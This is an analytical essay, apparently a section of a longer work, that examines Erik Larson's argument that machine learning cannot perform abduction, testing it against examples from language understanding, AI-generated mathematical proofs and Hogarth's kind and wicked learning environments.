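Some conditions interact. A bruise may be visible on a dark apple in good light and on a pale apple in dim light, but invisible on a dark apple in dim light. Instead of holding out a random sample, the developer can train the model on photographs of the first two kinds and test it on the third. If it does well, she has some evidence that it can combine what it has learned about skin and light, but no evidence that it can handle a condition missing from all the photographs.

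## Whether induction itself is the limit

A developer who adds photos of more orchards to her training data still relies on past cases. In *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the computer scientist Erik Larson argued that no amount of such data would produce a system that copes with the open world, because induction itself is the problem. If he is right, broader training can delay the failures but not prevent them.

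### Explaining a wet street

Larson's argument depends on abduction, which the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce described in the nineteenth century. Abduction is reasoning from an observation to a hypothesis that would explain it. In FARSIGHT's interview *Is Artificial Intelligence a Myth?*, Larson contrasts it with deduction. "It's raining, so the streets are wet" is a deduction from the rule that rain wets streets. "The streets are wet, so perhaps it's raining" is an abduction, and it could be wrong because a burst fire hydrant would also explain the wet streets.

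TechTalks' *Abductive inference* extends the example. The sun is out and the pavement is dry, so you give up the idea of rain. Then you notice a road-washing tanker parked down the street and conclude that it wet the road. In *The Myth of AI with Erik J Larson*, Larson told Moritz that abduction typically starts from one surprising event, whereas in induction you look for a rule that covers many past events.

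Someone has to think of the tanker first, and then judge it more likely than rain. The second step can be simple arithmetic. Suppose rain wets the street on 30 mornings in 100 and a tanker on two, so rain starts out 15 times as likely. Suppose also that rain leaves the pavement dry one time in 1,000, and a tanker nine times in ten. A dry pavement then multiplies the odds in favour of the tanker by 900, which makes the tanker 60 times as likely as rain.

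But this calculation can't produce a burst pipe as the explanation unless someone has put burst pipes on the list. Larson dismisses Bayesian networks, which perform such calculations, as "abduction in name only".

### Larson's argument in five premises

1. Machine learning is induction. Larson's phrase is "only induction".
2. Induction extends only the regularities in its data. As he told TechTalks, "the inferences have to be in the data, so to speak".
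3. Open settings demand conclusions that are not in the data. A busy city street, Larson writes, "is full of exceptions".
4. Those conclusions need abduction, which he calls "central and irreplaceable" in open-ended situations.
5. Abduction doesn't reduce to induction or deduction, and the two "can't be combined to get a third".

Machine learning will therefore fail in open settings, even with hand-written rules added. Larson does not rule out machine intelligence, since nature has produced intelligence, but he thinks it needs a discovery nobody has made.

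A reviewer for the Independent Institute reduces the book to the argument that computers don't have human-level intelligence because it requires abduction, which no one knows how to program. This version has a gap, because trained networks can do things that nobody knew how to program. For example, the network that learned to add on a 113-hour clock used a circular method that no programmer gave it. The book's longer argument is better because it concerns what learning from data can produce.

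### Two meanings of induction

Larson defines machine learning as acquiring knowledge from experience. If that is all induction means, premise 1 is true almost by definition. But he also calls Go programs "glorified enumerative induction engines", and enumerative induction is the much narrower practice of generalizing from a count of similar cases, as with Russell's white swans. In that sense, premise 2 is plausible but premise 1 is false, because every working system also has an inductive bias that its data didn't supply.

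Larson illustrates the difficulty with a turkey, his version of Russell's chicken. He writes that if someone told the turkey it was playing a game whose goal was to avoid becoming dinner, it might hide on Christmas Eve. But it would then have prior knowledge and would no longer be "a good inductivist turkey". By that standard, no trained network is purely inductive either, because it also has prior knowledge.

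In *Nothing New Under the Sun*, the philosopher Wolfgang Pietsch accepts that language models are inductive but argues that they use a logic of "difference-making" and can infer general laws. Such a learner tracks what changes when one circumstance changes, which can reveal more than a count of past cases. If Pietsch is right, premise 1 is true and premise 2 is false.

Training by trial and error is still induction in the broad sense, because the system generalizes from the results of earlier attempts. But the system can also make observations that were missing from its data. Larson objects that "all machine learning is a time-slice of the past", though everything people have observed is in the past too. The description fits a fixed collection of photographs well, but it is a weaker objection to an agent that can open a hydrant and see where the water goes.

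Searching through possible moves in Go is closer to deduction, as is a calculator's arithmetic, since both work out the consequences of fixed rules. Looking up a web page is more like making an observation. Larson told TechTalks that search and learning are both useful but that neither is abductive. So his case against a system that learns, searches and uses tools depends on premise 5.

### Whether a combination can form hypotheses

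Larson's reason for premise 5 is that the three types of inference are "formally distinct". This doesn't rule out producing one of them by combining the other two. Subtraction and comparison are distinct from division, but a program can divide 17 by 5 by subtracting 5 until the remainder is smaller than 5. When FARSIGHT asked whether enough complexity might produce intelligence as a new trait, Larson said he had no strong scientific position.

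Solomonoff induction shows how induction might include abduction in principle, because its list of candidates already includes every explanation a computer can express, but no real system can work through that list. There are about 10^30 sequences of 100 binary digits, and a computer testing a billion per second would need about 40 trillion years to test them all. A real system has to try promising candidates early, which is close to Larson's description of abduction as guessing which of "effectively infinite possibilities" are plausible.

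The guesses must also be better than random. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that if a statistician tries random rules until one passes a held-out test, that rule will do no better than chance on new cases. Scientists who can't express their expectations as starting probabilities can contribute them as a series of guesses to test. Good guesses therefore serve the same purpose as a good inductive bias, and choosing among programs amounts to forming hypotheses if the system can find good candidates quickly.

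Good guesses seem to depend largely on experience. Larson told Moritz that people draw on "a very large knowledge network" when something surprises them. Nobody would think of the tanker without having learned that tankers carry water. A language model has learned about tankers from text and can suggest one for a street it has never encountered.

Some researchers doubt that this is abduction. Floridi and co-authors (2025) argue that language models only appear to reason abductively. *LLMs Can See the Smoke but not the Fire* (Steiglechner, Mahler and Lohmann, 2026) calls these models' ability to infer hidden explanations "poorly understood" and introduces a test of it, Elenchos. The title implies that the models notice evidence more readily than they find its cause.

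The hardest cases for induction are new scientific theories. Larson's example is Copernicus, who put the sun at the centre although astronomers had centuries of data organized around the earth. The New Atlantis' *Can Machines Have Common Sense?* notes that the idea initially had little data or predictive power behind it. The network that predicted orbits without discovering Newton's law failed in roughly the way Larson would expect. A similar network learned to represent forces after researchers changed its inductive biases, but they already knew which law they wanted it to find. GPT-6 Astra, however, wrote down rules for unfamiliar ARC-AGI-3 games and checked its predictions against what happened, which looks very much like forming and testing hypotheses.

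### When a new case needs an explanation

Premise 3 is true of only some cases in open settings. A robot in an unfamiliar home mostly encounters cups and drawers that resemble earlier ones. Julian Togelius, a computer scientist at New York University, told Tech Monitor that self-driving cars could be useful fairly soon if cities redesigned their streets to make driving easier for them and lawmakers changed liability rules. His point was that people can reduce the number of exceptions instead of building a machine that can handle them all, though he wasn't recommending these changes.

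Contrary to premise 4, not every new case calls for abduction. A self-driving car can brake for a sofa in the road without inferring how it got there. Researchers can use the transport formula to deduce the effect of an exercise programme in a city that has never tried it. Abduction becomes important when the right response depends on the cause. If the apple model suddenly flags half the fruit in a shed, someone has to think of possible causes, such as hail, a dirty lens or a new variety, before deciding what to do.

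### The language questions in Larson's book

Larson also argued in his book for a more specific "empirical constraint": a clue that helps in training is useless unless the program can also extract it from new cases. For example, an article might report that a company called Blue Box has "decided to name the operating system 'Blue Box'". A reader can see that the second "Blue Box" is a product, but Larson thought a program for labelling names couldn't use this kind of context.

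Mind Matters' *No AI Overlords?* (2021) gives a similar example from a type of test called a Winograd schema. In the sentence "The city councillors refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence", "they" refers to the councillors. Changing "feared" to "advocated" makes "they" refer to the demonstrators. AI systems of the time repeatedly failed questions like this.

Two years later, Larson admitted in a talk that ChatGPT had overcome language problems he had expected to last (Horgan 2023, *Cutting Through the ChatGPT Hype*). By 2026, Larson wrote in *After AI* that Anthropic had "impressively" gone about answering the hard questions in his book. He has also joined a lawsuit against the company for using the book in training, so its models may have been trained on those questions. New sentences of the same kind would be a better test. But Larson doesn't explain the progress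 away as memorization, and he calls it a "quantum jump" in capability.

He complains in *After AI* that this success has taught people nothing interesting about their own intelligence. That may be true, but it is a different claim from the book's prediction that attempts to combine induction and deduction are "always doomed to fail".

Larson (2026), in *The Top 5 Misconceptions About AI Right Now*, puts more weight on grounding, or how a word such as "cup" comes to refer to a particular cup on a table. He expects models to do worse in slightly novel physical situations, such as a container with an unusual opening. People can test this prediction, and the robots that handled oddly shaped objects poorly offer it some support. He adds that self-driving cars don't yet "work", which is hard to reconcile with Waymo's 56.7 million miles.

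### Proofs that nobody had written

Open problems in mathematics offer a cleaner test of premise 2. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the number grows barely faster than n. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture in May 2026 by finding arrangements with about n^1.014 such pairs. Nine mathematicians signed a companion paper on the proof. Quanta Magazine reports that the proof used a branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to the problem before, and that related techniques solved other important problems within days.

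OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* followed in August, with results from the then unreleased Astra and proofs in Lean, a language in which software can check every step. SiliconANGLE (2026) explains that mathematicians still have to confirm that each formal statement matches the original problem, and that none of the ten results had been peer reviewed. Caution was reasonable, because an OpenAI executive had claimed in October 2025 that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems, when it had found solutions already in the literature.

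A list of successes also reveals little about how often a model fails. eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* notes that OpenAI had tried other major problems without success but had not disclosed how many. It calls for choosing a set of problems in advance and counting every failure.

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) uses 68 Erdős problems that Bloom, who runs a website tracking such problems, chose for their interest and difficulty from the 652 still open in August 2026. Each system had to prove or disprove the conjectures in Lean without human help. Epoch AI (2026) allowed one attempt per problem and limited each attempt to $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, or 3%. It can't have recalled the solutions from training, since no model that Epoch tested had a published knowledge cutoff later than June 2026, when all 68 problems were still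 unsolved. People and AI systems have since solved 17 of the problems between them, so more than two were within reach.

If premise 2 means that a trained system can never reach a true conclusion absent from its data, one verified solution refutes it. Larson could reply that every theorem is implicit in the axioms, but by that standard no mathematician has gone beyond the data either. The 3% figure is more relevant to reliability. OpenAI's release of 722 mathematical manuscripts in October 2026 may eventually be much stronger evidence of what its models can do, but the number of manuscripts is only an upper limit on the number of correct and important results.

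### Mathematics as a controlled setting

Mathematics has most of what makes a controlled environment easy to learn in. The rules of proof don't change, nobody interferes with them, and the points on a plane don't react to a conjecture. People also chose the problems and stated them precisely, so solving them leaves out a large part of the work of explaining a surprise.

The most important advantage is the checker. In the fixed-budget test, Lean could reject every faulty proof, so a 3% success rate still produced two usable results. If a doctor received explanations for 68 puzzling cases and only two were right, the whole set would be worse than useless without something like Lean to identify those two. Checking by hand is slow even in mathematics. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* reports that in the first round of First Proof,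 a set of research problems for AI systems, the models together solved perhaps eight problems but also produced thousands of pages of "garbage".

The mathematical results are strong evidence against the claim that learned systems can't go beyond their data. They are much weaker evidence against the claim that these systems are unreliable in open settings, where no software can confirm an answer such as whether a tanker made a street wet.

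### Kind and wicked environments

People form hypotheses all the time, and they also learn the wrong lessons. The psychologist Robin Hogarth called a learning environment "kind" if its feedback teaches the right lesson and "wicked" if its feedback misleads. Chess is kind, because a bad move usually leads to trouble and the rules stay the same. His best-known example of a wicked environment involves an early twentieth-century doctor famous for predicting typhoid before patients had symptoms. The doctor examined patients' tongues with his fingers, going from bed to bed without washing his hands. Many of the patients he picked out did develop typhoid, because his hands had spread it to them.

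In later work with Tomás Lejarraga and Emre Soyer, Hogarth described a kind environment as one in which the setting where people learn matches the setting where they use what they have learned. Checking for that match is very close to checking whether two distributions are the same. The doctor had the further problem that each successful prediction strengthened his confidence in the method that had made it come true, so more cases from the same ward would have made the problem worse.

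Larson (2025), in *The AI Enthusiast's Fantasy*, argues that psychologists have exaggerated human irrationality by judging people against standards suited to "small world" problems such as poker, which have known rules and a clear best answer. This may be a fair criticism of some laboratory puzzles, but it doesn't excuse the doctor's mistake about a real disease.

The doctor was capable of abduction and still missed the explanation, which was on his own hands. A machine's failure in a wicked environment therefore doesn't show that it lacks abduction, and adding abduction wouldn't guarantee success. But human failures don't show that machines are as good as people at noticing when something is wrong. They also don't make a machine's mistakes acceptable, especially when hundreds of hospitals use the same model and may repeat its mistakes.

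Larson is right that machine learning is induction in the broad sense, and that open settings sometimes require conclusions that no past case contains. But the claims that induction can only extend regularities in its data and that every new conclusion needs abduction are false as general rules, and Larson hasn't shown that abduction is beyond any combination of learning, search and experiment. Larson's complaint in the 2023 talk, as reported by Horgan, that there was "no principled way to say beforehand" which questions would make ChatGPT fail, holds up better than the argument in the book. That unpredictability matters less to a mathematician with a proof checker, which will reject a bad proof before anyone relies on it, than to a doctor, who may discover a mistake only when the patient gets worse.
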